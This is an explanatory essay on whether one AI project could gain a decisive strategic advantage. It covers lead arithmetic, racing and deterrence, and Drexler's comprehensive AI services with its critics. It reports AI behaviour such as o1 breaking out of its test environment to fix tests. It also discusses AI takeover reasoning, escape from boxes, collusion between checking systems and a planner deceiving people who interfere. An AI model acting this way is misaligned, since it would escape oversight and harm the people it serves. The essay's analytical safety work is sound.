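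Bostrom's "crossover" is the point after which an AI's own work drives most of its improvement; before it, most of the improvement comes from outside the project. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading group on this part of the book, Katja Grace (2014) noted that the rest of the world must therefore be improving at a similar speed before the crossover, so the leader's rivals are less likely to be standing still when it gets there.

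Wu's objections are mostly about the later steps. The leader may not know about rivals that work in secret, so it may be unable to disable them. Getting strong enough to resist domination usually takes less time than getting strong enough to dominate. An AI with several goals may have better ways to achieve them than world domination. Wu accepts that the usual human restraints would have less effect on an AI. That seems right for an AI that pursues one open-ended goal, but nobody knows whether developers will build one.

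### What a four-month lead is worth

As with the length of tasks that AI can complete, a fixed delay matters more the faster everyone is moving. If a capability grows exponentially and the follower is always the same length of time behind, the leader's advantage is

advantage = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

A four-month lead amounts to a third of a doubling if capability doubles once a year, and four doublings if it doubles every month. The table also shows how long a lead would have to be to give a 10,000-fold advantage. Participants in Grace's reading group discussed that as roughly the advantage a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to outcompete the rest of the world.

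| Capability doubles every | Advantage from a four-month lead | Lead needed for a 10,000-fold advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.26 times | 13 years |
| 4 months | 2 times | 4.4 years |
| 1 month | 16 times | 13 months |
| 1 week | about 170,000 times | 3 months |

Christiano commented that even a 10,000-fold gain would give such a team only a modest share of world output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Leading AI companies now spend far more than a billion dollars a year, so they would need a smaller gain. Still, a four-month lead would be enough on its own only if capability doubled much faster than once a month, or if the leader could win by some means other than size.

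Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects something close to the last row of the table. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as writing that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because months could separate roughly human-level AI from AI far beyond it. His essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, compares the resulting military advantage with that of nuclear weapons.

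The table assumes that the lag stays at four months however fast AI improves. If followers sped up as much as the leader, so that their lag was always a third of a doubling time, the advantage would stay at 1.26 in every row. The last two rows cover the speeds at which Hanson expected the whole world economy to double, but he didn't forecast domination, because he expected improvements to spread faster too. The disagreement therefore depends on whether copying speeds up along with research.

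Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a leader could still gain decisive control in a soft takeoff. He accepted Christiano's forecast of a change like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He guessed that during the last 300 years, a country would have needed a 30-year lead to conquer everyone else. He thought the Germany of 1939, for example, could have beaten the whole world of 1910. At the forecast speed, the lead needed would shrink to between about four months and three years.

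He didn't expect leaks and spying to speed up nearly as much, because they would still depend on people and institutions. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thought a whole economy was much harder to seal off than one AI project. Even with spies inside the American atomic bomb project, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States did. He thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that a single project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

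One of his figures looks too high. He wrote that a six-month lead would be like a lead of 15 to 150 years in the industrial era, but at 10 to 100 times the speed, it would be like a lead of 5 to 50 years. It would reach his 30-year threshold only if progress were at least 60 times faster. That threshold is a guess. He says he is not a historian, and he called the post an argument by analogy.

### Out-innovating the rest of the world

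In a 2014 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson reviewed Bostrom's book and asked how one small project could become better at improving software than everyone else combined. He argued that the rest of the world is already trying as hard as it can, and that software that helps people write better software also helps people outside the project. A project that keeps its improvements secret stops others from building on them, but it also gives up revenue that would help it grow. He also thought that an AI that innovates well in every field would need thousands of good components, far more than a project the size of those that built the first nuclear weapons could produce.

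Hanson illustrated his disagreement with Bostrom by imagining someone in the year 1000 who knows only that "industry" is coming, that it will be powerful, and that it involves iron and coal. This person might picture a blacksmith forging an industry alone and using it to make the whole town submit. But industry needed thousands of inventions and thousands of people in many places. Hanson thought intelligence was similar, because the word only means being good at many mental tasks.

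The comparison fits how companies build AI today, with chips and data from all over the world. It fits a finished AI less well, because the owner of a capable AI can run as many copies as they have chips for, while the blacksmith couldn't copy his forge. Hanson did allow an exception for ems. An em that almost works is nearly useless, so the last improvement might bring a sudden gain.

Kokotajlo used a simple model to try to answer the question about out-innovating the world. In it, each project can use all public improvements plus its own secret ones. If the world publishes 100 improvements a month, the leader keeps another 5 to itself, and the runner-up keeps 4, then after 20 months the leader can use 2,100 improvements and the runner-up 2,080. The leader has pulled further ahead even though nearly all the progress happened elsewhere.

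That answers Hanson's claim that the leader must innovate faster than everyone else together. But in this example the leader is less than 1 percent ahead. Kokotajlo expected self-improvement to widen the gap quickly, but how much it would widen depends again on how strong the feedback is. Secrecy produces a large lead only if the secret improvements matter much more than the public ones, or if small leads grow very fast.

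He also thought a project could survive without selling much, and gave the example of DeepMind, which was then losing about a billion dollars a year for its parent company. Governments could also fund a project. In 2008 Shulman doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave such a project under a private firm's control.

### Whether a large lead would be enough

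From July 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country that had tested a nuclear weapon, and it didn't take over the world. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* treats this as a decisive advantage that America chose not to use, and mentions that the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack in 1947. One participant in Grace's reading group similarly thought the few early bombs, quickly replenished, might have been enough. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recently survived losing much of its land, army and industry to Germany, so losing several cities wouldn't have crippled it and might have led it to overrun the rest of Europe.

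The reply seems stronger, at least for the years when America had only a few bombs. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may require much more than the power to destroy. But another participant pointed out that America would probably not have gambled even if it had thought it had a 50% chance of success, whereas an AI that didn't mind risk might. So America's restraint may not be a good guide to what an AI would do.

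The Spanish conquests in the Americas, by contrast, suggest that a lead can become lasting control. Cortés and Pizarro each defeated an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards. Critics in the group attributed much of this success to disease and many thousands of local allies. Kokotajlo answered that an AI would have allies too, and might win by advising one side in a human war.

Physical limits make a modest advantage less useful. Takahashi defines a decisive strategic advantage as having an effective countermeasure to every move an opponent could make, which requires predicting those moves. Many prediction problems get exponentially harder as they grow. If each extra step of foresight takes ten times as much computing power, an AI with 16 times its rival's computing power can see only about one step further. Developing new chips and other machines also requires physical experiments,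 which take time however fast the AI thinks. But Takahashi accepts that a lucky, temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to make further gains before the others caught up.

A leader might not have to beat its rivals at everything. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* lists new weapons of mass destruction, and cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, as ways an AI lead could become decisive. Either could work for an actor with a small share of the world economy. Christiano thought others were more likely to seize a successful firm's assets than the firm was to seize theirs, unless the relative value of different resources changed suddenly. If AI research abruptly became nearly all that counted, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might have 90 percent, though he didn't think this likely.

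### Total tech wars

In 2008 Hanson worried that this way of thinking was dangerous. In a total war, each side believes that the other will accept nothing short of complete victory, that surrender is unacceptable, and that any gain for one side is a loss for the other. Each side then refuses to cooperate and puts everything into winning. Hanson argued that a total war exists whenever a substantial group believes that it does. If people see a technology as the decisive battle in such a war, they stop sharing it and start racing, even if nothing about the technology requires it.

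He agreed that any big new technology lets some people win far more than others, and that underdogs welcome this while leaders fear it. But nearly all conflicts take place within systems of law and property, where winners rarely use their gains to hurt the losers much. Governments have also wasted a lot of money on technology races because they overestimated the advantage of being first. So he wanted to know what made AI different from other big technologies.

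Yudkowsky objected to the phrase and preferred "winner take all", meaning a technology that tends to give one local group or system the option of becoming a singleton. Whether that group or system would use the option, or hurt anyone, was a separate question. He thought an AI that didn't care about people would find the choice easy. If sharing its technology and trading was worth 10 to it and taking over the universe was worth 1,000, it would take over. Hanson replied that an AI that sees itself in a total war would of course fight, but that Yudkowsky hadn't yet said what made an AI "unfriendly".

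Yudkowsky used his three kinds of field to answer Hanson. He thought a self-fulfilling prophecy was possible only where the technological landscape is steep enough for one competitor to dominate unless everyone shares. He thought the landscape of AI has "upward cliffs", where sharing isn't enough. Everyone might trade improvements until one project makes a further discovery that lets it take over. Or a project might leave the agreement, keep watching what the others publish, and add its own secret work. Hanson replied that Yudkowsky needed a very good argument to claim that AI was far more winner-take-all than any earlier technology, and hadn't yet given one.

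The short leads of recent models are some evidence against cliffs at the current level of AI, but they don't rule out one higher up. Hanson's warning also applies more widely than Yudkowsky allowed. People don't know whether there is a cliff, and if enough of them believe in one, they may race towards it even if it doesn't exist. Hanson compared a project that announces a plan to take over the world to a person who threatens to step on an ant and badly underestimates what the ant can do in return.

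Hanson and Yudkowsky were closer on what to do if a cliff existed. Hanson said he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition under those assumptions. Yudkowsky wanted some lasting global authority in any case, because he thought a future of many competing powers would be terrible. If AI couldn't improve itself fast enough to take over, he would try for a shared system controlled by a majority vote of people's uploaded minds.

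### Rivals who see it coming

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a proposal for national strategy by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, gives a warning similar to Hanson's. It argues that states would sabotage a rival's project if the rival came close to a monopoly on superintelligence. The paper calls the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" and models it on nuclear deterrence. On this view, a lead endangers the state that holds it, and an American crash programme would usually lead to extreme escalation.

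The AI Futures Project published a scenario called *AI 2027* in 2025. Discussing it, Astral Codex Ten similarly suggests that if everyone could see that America would have superintelligence three months before China, China might consider attacking American data centres. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes the fear behind such decisions as a fear of "trampling", in which a country uses a decisive advantage to threaten another's survival. It also describes how a small initial lead might compound into a large one, which would give rivals a reason to act early.

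Sabotage works as a deterrent only if rivals notice the project in time. They might have months if its lead grew slowly, but perhaps no time if the takeoff lasted days. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that attacks on the most advanced projects could slow AI for a while but are unlikely to stop it permanently, and that the threat of attacks could lead to war. Deterrence might therefore delay a decisive advantage more reliably than it could prevent one.

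Rivals may also steal what they can't build. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that American research is vulnerable to espionage and sabotage, especially from China. A stolen model could quickly close most of a gap, though the thief would still need enough chips to run it and would fall behind again unless it could steal or build the next one. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the assumption that a temporary advantage in speed becomes permanent, arguing that AI leads erode much faster than people who favour racing suppose, partly because computing efficiency keeps improving. This is good evidence about leads so far, but people who expect a decisive advantage expect the pattern to break at some level of capability.

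Coalitions could also limit a leader by pooling their research or denying the leader access to it. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder with AI than with trade, because he believed AI progress depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would itself be a project with a decisive advantage.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models mathematically when two countries would rather pause. The answer depends on the gap between their capabilities and on how likely a race is to end in catastrophe. In some conditions both prefer to pause, and in others a race is the only stable outcome. In a range that the paper calls "Trust", both would rather pause together than race, but each fears that the other will carry on. Hanson's point applies most strongly here, because what each country expects of the other can decide the result.

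By July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo now directs, was recommending that governments delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its plan, as Lawfare describes it, calls for America and China to be extremely open with each other about AI research so that neither has to race. Each country would have to be confident that the other had no secret project. Yudkowsky raised the same problem in 2008, when he imagined a group that published its method for improving ems and had to trust that none of its partners was holding back a trick that made their ems ten times faster.

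## Comprehensive AI services: Drexler's alternative

A lead gives lasting control only if someone uses it to take control. In Bostrom's scenario, that can be the AI itself, a single agent that improves itself and then acts on the world to pursue its goals. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that developers could automate all of AI research and reach superhuman ability at every task without building such an agent. He called his model comprehensive AI services (CAIS).

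Drexler worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, across the hall from Bostrom, and had been sharing parts of the report as online documents since late 2016. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who discussed the model with him several times, compared it to Drexler's work on nanotechnology in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Thinking Complete, 2019). In that work, Drexler had argued for precise manufacturing at the scale of atoms instead of machines that copy themselves. In both cases he wanted the benefits of a powerful technology without a product that reproduces or improves itself.

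### How automated research leads to general ability

Drexler starts from the fact that AI systems come out of research and development, which consists of many separate tasks, such as inventing training algorithms, building benchmarks, designing chips and testing prototypes. None of these requires an ability to do everything. He then reasons that if AI can gradually automate all human tasks, and the remaining work in AI research consists of human tasks, AI can gradually automate AI research too. Anyone who accepts the first premise has to accept the conclusion. The argument leaves open how quickly this would happen and which tasks would go first, and Drexler said his model needed no assumption about either.

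Drexler could point to examples from 2017 in which software had found better settings for training runs, better rules for adjusting a network during training, and better network designs. In a 2018 talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, he recalled a senior person at DeepMind telling him that one of these jobs would need human judgment. DeepMind researchers then published a method that did it better than people. People still had to define the range of designs the software searched, and Drexler expected new ideas to depend on human insight for some time. But if software took over the routine work of trying ideas out, each human idea would reach a finished system sooner.

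This creates a feedback loop, because each better training method joins the common stock of tools that researchers use to find the next one. The growth equations for self-improving AI apply here as well, with A standing for the quality of the whole stock of software rather than one program's ability. Drexler thought this was the shortest path to an intelligence explosion, because a self-improving agent would need the same research skills and would also have to combine them in one system that could act on its own. He therefore thought that people who dismissed an intelligence explosion because such agents seemed far away were too complacent.

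Drexler treats building a service as another task that AI services can do. When a client needs something that no existing service can do, the service-building services train a new system or combine existing ones. The collection can therefore extend itself to any task, even if each service can do only a few. In the talk, he explained that "comprehensive" in CAIS serves the same purpose as "general" in AGI, and that he avoided "AGI" because people who use the term usually mean an agent. He also conceded that he was "abusing" the word "asymptotic", by which he meant that the services keep getting broader and better without ever having to be complete.

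Drexler's CAIS model challenges the premise that general ability must come in one system, but it leaves open whether many companies would share the gains or one project could pull ahead of the rest. One company could own every service in the collection. Drexler wrote that automated research is compatible with both strong and weak centralisation, and that faster progress could greatly concentrate ability.

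### Services, agents and learning

For Drexler, a service delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Its client may be a person or another program. He had no sharp definition of an agent, but in the talk he said he would use the word for a system that plans, interacts with the world, and is best understood as pursuing goals.

By these definitions, a system can be both an agent and a service. A driverless car is an agent because it plans and acts, and a service because its job ends when the passenger arrives. A translation program is only a service. An AI told to maximise a company's profits for ever would be an agent but not a service. Drexler expected people to want many agents that are also services, like the driverless car. In his model, AI development produces agents along with translators and image classifiers, and no agent has to be in charge of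 the development.

He also thought that people confuse two meanings of intelligence. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for solving hard problems. An expert who lost the ability to form new memories could still solve them. The two abilities are hard to separate in people, but AI developers routinely separate them by training a system and then releasing a fixed version. A company with a fleet of driverless cars can pool the cars' recordings, train an improved version centrally and send it to every car. Each car drives well without learning anything itself. Drexler concluded that self-modification is a poor default picture of how AI improves, and that a fixed system is easier to test before anyone relies on it.

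### Building a translation service

Translation was Drexler's favourite example. A translator does better work if it knows about history, chemistry and human motives, so the best possible translator might know more than any person. It would still be a mathematical function that takes in one string of characters and puts out another. In the talk, he offered this as an example of superintelligence that isn't an agent.

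Suppose a hospital wants a service that translates its discharge letters from English into Vietnamese. The table follows the request through the kinds of components Drexler lists. The hospital and the details of what each component does not retain are invented to show how his model could work.

| Component | Receives | Produces | Doesn't keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant | The hospital's request and its answers to questions | A written specification | The conversation |
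| Approval model | The specification | A prediction of what patients and doctors would object to | The specification |
| Competing designers | The specification and the likely objections | Several plans | Other clients' plans |
| Builder | The chosen plan and sample translations | A trained translator | The samples |
| Reviewers | The translator and some test letters | A list of errors | Earlier reviews |
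| Translator | One letter | The letter in Vietnamese | The letter |
| Upgrader | Corrections from all the hospitals that use the service | A new version for the reviewers to test | The corrections |

The consultant might learn that the hospital wants drug names left in English. The approval model might predict that patients would be angry if the translator softened a bad diagnosis. The reviewers might find that the translator confuses "twice a day" with "every two days", and then the builder has to try again. Hospital staff then decide whether the translator is good enough to use.

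The arrangement as a whole stores the specification, the error lists and the corrections, but staff can read these files, and each component receives only the ones it needs. The upgrader produces a separate program, which replaces the old translator after passing its tests, so no component rewrites itself.

Suppose the builder needs ten days to train a translator, and the supplier uses the same components to develop a training method that takes five. Every later translator then arrives sooner, and so does the next experiment on training methods. This is recursive improvement, even though each component did one job and stopped.

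### The claims about safety

Bostrom argued that an AI with almost any open-ended goal would have reasons to protect itself and gather resources, because both would help it reach the goal. Drexler replied that these aims would not help a system with a small job and a deadline. If developers reward a translation system for quality and penalise it for using computing time, taking over more computers lowers its score. He thought that stronger optimisation would therefore keep a system closer to its task. Shah (2019) compares this to vehicles in a summary of the report, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*. Optimising a car for racing and a bus for carrying passengers doesn't produce one vehicle that can do everything.

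Shah notes in his summary that a bounded system may still seek resources or freedom if they help with the task before its deadline. A commenter, Donald Hobson, argued that any box developers build around an AI will be full of holes they can't recognise. Shah answered that an AI would need practice to get good at breaking out, and that training would discourage its first attempts because they wouldn't help with the task.

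This now looks too hopeful. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mentions that OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Fixing a test is a bounded job, and leaving the environment helped o1 do it. So giving an AI a limited task can remove its motive to take over the world and still leave it with a motive to break rules.

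Drexler's second safety claim depends on separating roles. He accepted that people may never understand the inside of a neural network, but they can know what each network receives, what it can call on and what it produces. Developers can also let a system use an outside tool during training so that it doesn't have to acquire the tool's abilities itself. If the translator in the hospital example started requesting access to the payroll system, staff could see that something had gone wrong even without knowing why.

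Third, he wanted different systems to check each other. When a single AI both proposes a plan and evaluates it, a flaw in that AI can affect both steps. Drexler suggested that some systems should compete to propose solutions while others compete to find fault with them, and he thought that collusion between them would be fragile. In 2023 he said that collusion would be even harder if the systems differed in knowledge and role, and if the critics had no memory of earlier dealings and so could not return favours. That is a reasonable defence against collusion, but critics that learned from the same data may miss the same error without colluding.

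The approval model would be a further check, because an AI planning actions could first consult its predictions of what people would object to. In the talk, Drexler quoted a remark by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, that people were imagining superintelligence without common sense. Drexler expected developers to be able to predict people's objections very well before they had very powerful AI, if only because companies want to sell things.

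He also didn't think that human oversight would slow research much. He reasoned that work on basic technology, such as better training algorithms, could run quickly with little guidance because it doesn't act on the world. Building an application needs human guidance anyway, to make sure the client gets what they asked for. The weak point is that a flaw in a basic training method would end up in every application that uses it.

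Drexler still devoted a section of the report to the "ample risks" of AI services, which include helping criminals, making products more addictive and making it easier to build dangerous agents. Because his model allows for very fast progress, he thought ordinary harms could arrive sooner than people expected. He worried more about how people would use AI than about AI's own choices.

### The pressure to build agents

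Gwern Branwen, who writes about machine learning, had already argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that services which only give advice would lose out to agents. He uses "tool AIs" to mean systems that produce information and leave all the actions to people. His first argument is economic. People want directions only as a means of reaching their destination. Having a person approve each step also takes time. If approval accounts for half the delay in a trading system, no improvement to the software can make the system more than twice as fast.

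Keeping a person involved also takes up a larger share of the time as the AI improves. If an AI spends 90 minutes on a job and a person then spends 10 minutes checking it, removing the check saves 10 percent of the time. If a better AI does its part in one minute, removing the check makes the whole job 11 times faster. The person's check may also stop being useful. Gwern notes that in "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, players first used the software to catch blunders. By around 2007, many wins came from the opposing human's mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

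This argument is stronger against advice-only systems than against CAIS, because Drexler's services can take actions. He agreed that the need for speed would push people to hand over "tactical" decisions, such as those made in the middle of a battle. For strategy, he thought quality mattered more than speed, and that a system able to make excellent decisions could offer people excellent options instead. In the talk, he imagined a military commander asking for plans with different trade-offs between the effect on enemy forces, civilian deaths and international opinion. He expected leaders to keep this choice because they wouldn't want to give up power.

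That is plausible for presidents and generals, who decide whether to replace themselves, but less so for everyone below them, because requiring their approval slows down the people above and costs them money. Ngo doubted that it would hold even for chief executives. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategy or on how another AI carries it out, the owners have no reason to keep paying one. They might then merge the systems into a single decision-maker and tell it to maximise shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and, by Ngo's account, considered it more relevant than the other threats people discussed.

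Gwern's second argument is that agents will also be more intelligent. An AI learns more efficiently if it can choose which examples to study, how long to think about each question and what to look up. He offers a short proof that an agent is never worse than a tool, because it can match any tool by declining to act and does better whenever acting helps. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act.

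But the proof is about performance, and it doesn't show that the best-performing system would have open-ended goals or that one system would have to make all these choices. In Drexler's model, one service can pick the training examples and another can tune the training run, and both can stop when they are done. Gwern's own examples include "attention", a way for a network to concentrate its computation on the most relevant parts of its input. A translation program that uses attention makes choices without pursuing anything outside the text.

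Scott Alexander raised a similar doubt in *Book Review*, his Slate Star Codex post about the report. He pointed out that even human perception involves deciding where to look, and wondered whether AIs that direct their own enquiries would eventually outperform those that don't. He also expected a system that can only suggest plans based on past data to be less effective than a self-directed agent, which would give people a reason to build the agent. Alexander wrote that Drexler disagreed, but that he didn't understand Drexler's reasons.

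Drexler reasoned that the services would already offer whatever the agent could, including the ability to develop new services. An agent that rewrote itself would add danger and instability but nothing that clients wanted. This argument holds only if the services are as good as the agent, which his other critics doubted.

### Whether the work divides into services

Ngo's main objection was that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single agent.

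He used the writing of his own comments as an example. As he wrote, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which drew on conversations, essays and a lot of background knowledge, and which kept changing. He couldn't see how separate services for understanding an idea, writing an essay and researching AI safety would share that work. A general AI could still have parts, but he thought letting it learn its own divisions would work better than using divisions that people can understand. If any division counted as a service, he noted, one could call each lobe of the human brain a "service" and conclude nothing about safety.

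Shah's preference for systems that learn a whole task led to an email exchange with Drexler, part of which Shah published. Drexler thought that a single agent seemed more efficient only because its workings were hidden. If a task requires planning, checking and specialist knowledge, these must exist somewhere inside the agent, and they are no simpler for being there. This is a good answer to the claim that one agent would be simpler to build, but not to Ngo, who accepted that the parts exist but denied that people should choose them.

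Shah treated this as separate from whether an integrated system would have long-term goals. He thought it reasonable to predict that integrated systems would still specialise in bounded tasks. Another commenter suggested a middle course in which services for classifying text, correcting spelling and translating all use one language model and send corrections back to it during training. Shah thought the main drawback would be that people could no longer understand what passed between the services.

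Alexander approached the same problem through tasks with little training data, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack. People rely on common sense for these, which seems to come from knowing about thousands of unrelated things. Drexler agreed that such a planner would need a broad model of the world and the ability to learn as it went, perhaps using designs that didn't exist yet. He still called it a service and didn't think it had to be an agent.

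Alexander also wondered whether developers might find agents easier to train than services. He suggested that AIs that taught themselves in simulated worlds might develop something like human drives, as humans did through evolution. Drexler thought AIs could learn human-like skills this way without acquiring human-like goals. The leading developers then gave their models broad knowledge of the world by training them on text, an approach neither man had discussed in detail.

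### When services add up to an agent

A system made of well-behaved services might not be well-behaved itself. Drexler argued that a group of agents needn't behave like one agent, even if each member is perfectly rational. In a standard example from voting theory, three advisers rank plans A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. A majority then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the group has no consistent goal to pursue even though each adviser's preferences are consistent.

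This shows that a collection of services doesn't have to act as an agent, though it might if one component directs the others. Ngo expected that combining services for new tasks would require an overseer with a broad understanding of the world. To carry out complex plans, the overseer would also need to work over very long periods, which would weaken the bounds that made the other services safe. If it had goals of its own, it could use the services to achieve them. He guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too, which would bring the argument back to whether divided systems can compete.

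The computer engineer Wei Dai made the objection more directly in the comments on Shah's summary. He asked why somebody couldn't connect a planning service to one that carries out plans, and give both access to the internet. If the user asked for a cure for cancer, a bounded planner could still produce a plan that involved deceiving anyone who might interfere.

Shah replied that Drexler wouldn't count this as an AGI agent, because nobody would have trained the combination to pursue one long-term goal and people could read the plan before anyone acted on it. Dai pointed out that someone in a hurry would drop the step that made plans readable. Another commenter, Peter McCluskey, thought Drexler would consider "cure cancer" too broad a request, and would expect responsible organisations to restrict access to the strongest planners. McCluskey called the assumption that such organisations would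 have those planners first one of the weakest parts of the analysis. Shah eventually agreed that how easily someone could turn services into an agent was a crux, and that Drexler's arguments on it weren't strong enough to convince everyone.

Dai's objection seems right. A planner that answers one question in ten minutes and stops is a bounded service, but a few lines of code can make it part of an unbounded system by repeatedly asking it what to do next and then doing it. Limits on individual services don't carry over to the systems built from them, so the safety of CAIS depends a great deal on who can connect the services and what they choose to build. Drexler hoped that people would use AI services to prepare strong defences before anyone built a dangerous agent. Dai doubted that they would have much time to do so.

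Ngo accepted that a system of services would be much less likely to cause a catastrophe than a single agent with open-ended goals. But he thought this was a reason for safety researchers to concentrate on such agents. Cutting a 50 percent risk by a tenth removes five percentage points, while cutting a 5 percent risk by nine-tenths removes only four and a half. He held this view less firmly than his others, and it depends on agents posing a much larger risk to begin with.

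### Drexler's view after large language models

OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after Drexler's report came out. In 2023 Drexler reviewed most of the report to see how it had held up. He thought its abstract model of how developers build and organise AI fitted well, although the technology was unlike anything he had anticipated.

Drexler had pictured specialised systems providing specialised services. Readers often took this to mean that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each job, and Alexander had explained the idea by saying that nobody would ask a campaign-running service to design a rocket. By 2023, one language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. Drexler responded that a general model makes specialised services easier to build, because developers can adapt it to a role with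 further training or a set of instructions. Many medical models are made this way. But the components of a service may now all be copies of one general system in different roles, which changes his picture a good deal.

Drexler accepted part of this. He had argued that a single general agent would be more complicated than a set of services, and he wrote that language models weakened this argument significantly but not decisively. General agents also seemed to him easier to build than he had thought, and he expected that people would probably build them. He still knew of no persuasive argument that they were more valuable or safer.

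Language models had learned a great deal about the world without having to act in it, which fitted Drexler's view that intelligence doesn't require goals. Yet the same models could play the part of an agent with almost any goal if prompted, which he called far from reassuring. He still expected harmful people to be a greater threat than AI with its own aims. He also predicted that the services people talk to would come to coordinate other models and end up doing what a general agent does. By then they would differ from such an agent mostly in how developers had built them and how easily people could inspect and correct them.

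### AI research inside the laboratories in 2026

AI research has changed gradually and unevenly, as Drexler expected. Coding changed first, at both OpenAI and Anthropic, while the supply of chips still limits large experiments. The engineers Anthropic surveyed said Claude made them more productive, so they were still doing the work with its help.

The improvement loop also involves the whole laboratory, as it does in Drexler's model. A Claude model helps engineers write the software and run the tests for its successor, which Anthropic then trains as a separate system, so the old model does not need to rewrite itself.

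The division of work between people and AI is less like the one Drexler described. In 2019, he expected that people would still come up with fundamental new ideas and choose what to search for for some time. Yet in Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview did better than human researchers more often than not. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and choosing between research options is easier than inventing a new field. Still, Drexler expected AI to take over this kind of judgment late, and the same model also writes code.

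The systems that laboratories now try to build fit Drexler's model least. Laboratories train general models to work as agents on long tasks, using tools and deciding for themselves what to do next. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, they do so because customers want such agents and selling them makes money. Drexler had predicted little demand for general agents because he expected separate services to do the same work as well or better. But customers with a large job often prefer to hand it to one system rather than assemble a set of services, and developers have found it practical to build that system from a general model.

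An agent like this can still meet his definition of a service, because the job has an end and a budget, but those limits are widening. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling at the pace Mozilla estimated for closed models, agents that can do a day's work could do a week's work about 13 months later and a year's work in under four years. Unlike a translator that forgets each letter and so has little opportunity to plan, an agent doing a year's work has to remember what it has tried, get the resources it needs and keep going when something stops it. Drexler expected short deadlines to make these habits useless.

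## Networks of agents tested against single agents

Drexler expected people to combine AI services on purpose, but general ability might also appear in a group of agents without anybody planning it. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, call this possibility "patchwork AGI". They think agents that each fall short of AGI could reach it together if each has skills the others lack and they can pass work to one another. Similarly, a research institution solves problems too broad for any one of its scientists.

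Their example is a financial analysis report. An orchestrator, an agent that divides up a job and assembles the results, asks a second agent to search for market news and company filings. A third agent, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. A fourth writes and runs code to look for trends in the figures. The orchestrator then summarises the results. Together, the four agents can do financial analysis that none of them can do alone.

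Cost is another reason to expect such networks. The most capable models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper model that is good enough. Even if prices fell a lot, a specialised model might still be slightly cheaper. Tomašev and colleagues therefore expect much of the progress to come from systems that send each task to the most suitable agent. AGI would then be a "state of affairs" in an economy of agents, and people would mostly direct and check the work.

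The change could be gradual, as agents add skills one by one. It could also be sudden, if the skills already exist in the network and a better orchestrator connects them all at once. Agents might even manage without an orchestrator by finding each other and buying the skills they need. People might not notice the change straight away, because a developer can run standard tests on one model, but a network may have no clear moment of arrival.

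Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general. People could be part of such a network, for example by doing physical work, as long as the agents set the goals and coordinate the work. A team doesn't pass this test if it only finishes a job faster or solves a few more problems because it makes more attempts.

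### How long a job one model can finish

One reason to expect networks is that single agents struggle with long tasks. Tomašev and colleagues write that most models score below three hours on METR's time horizon for software tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon depends on how long human experts take to do a task. METR gives AI agents more than a hundred software tasks and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time an expert needs. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. A 12-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take an expert 12 hours, though the agent may finish them much sooner.

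The table gives values that Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took from METR's data file in October 2026, with 95 percent confidence ranges in brackets.

| Model | Release | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |

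The best models could already handle tasks of more than three hours when the patchwork paper came out. But at an 80 percent success rate, even Opus 4.6 could handle only tasks of a little over an hour. A patchwork AGI is judged by what a network does routinely, so the 80 percent column is probably the better guide to how much work single agents leave for teams. The ranges are wide for the longest times partly because few tasks are that long. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the version that METR (2026) introduced in January take eight hours or more.

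The two horizons also show why dividing up a long job doesn't automatically help. Opus 4.6 has a 50 percent chance of finishing a 12-hour task alone. Suppose ten copies each take a piece of about 70 minutes, and each copy has an 80 percent chance of getting its piece right. If every piece has to be right and nobody repairs mistakes, the team succeeds only about 11 percent of the time (0.8^10 ≈ 0.107). To avoid this, the team needs some way to catch errors, or a job in which one bad piece doesn't ruin the rest.

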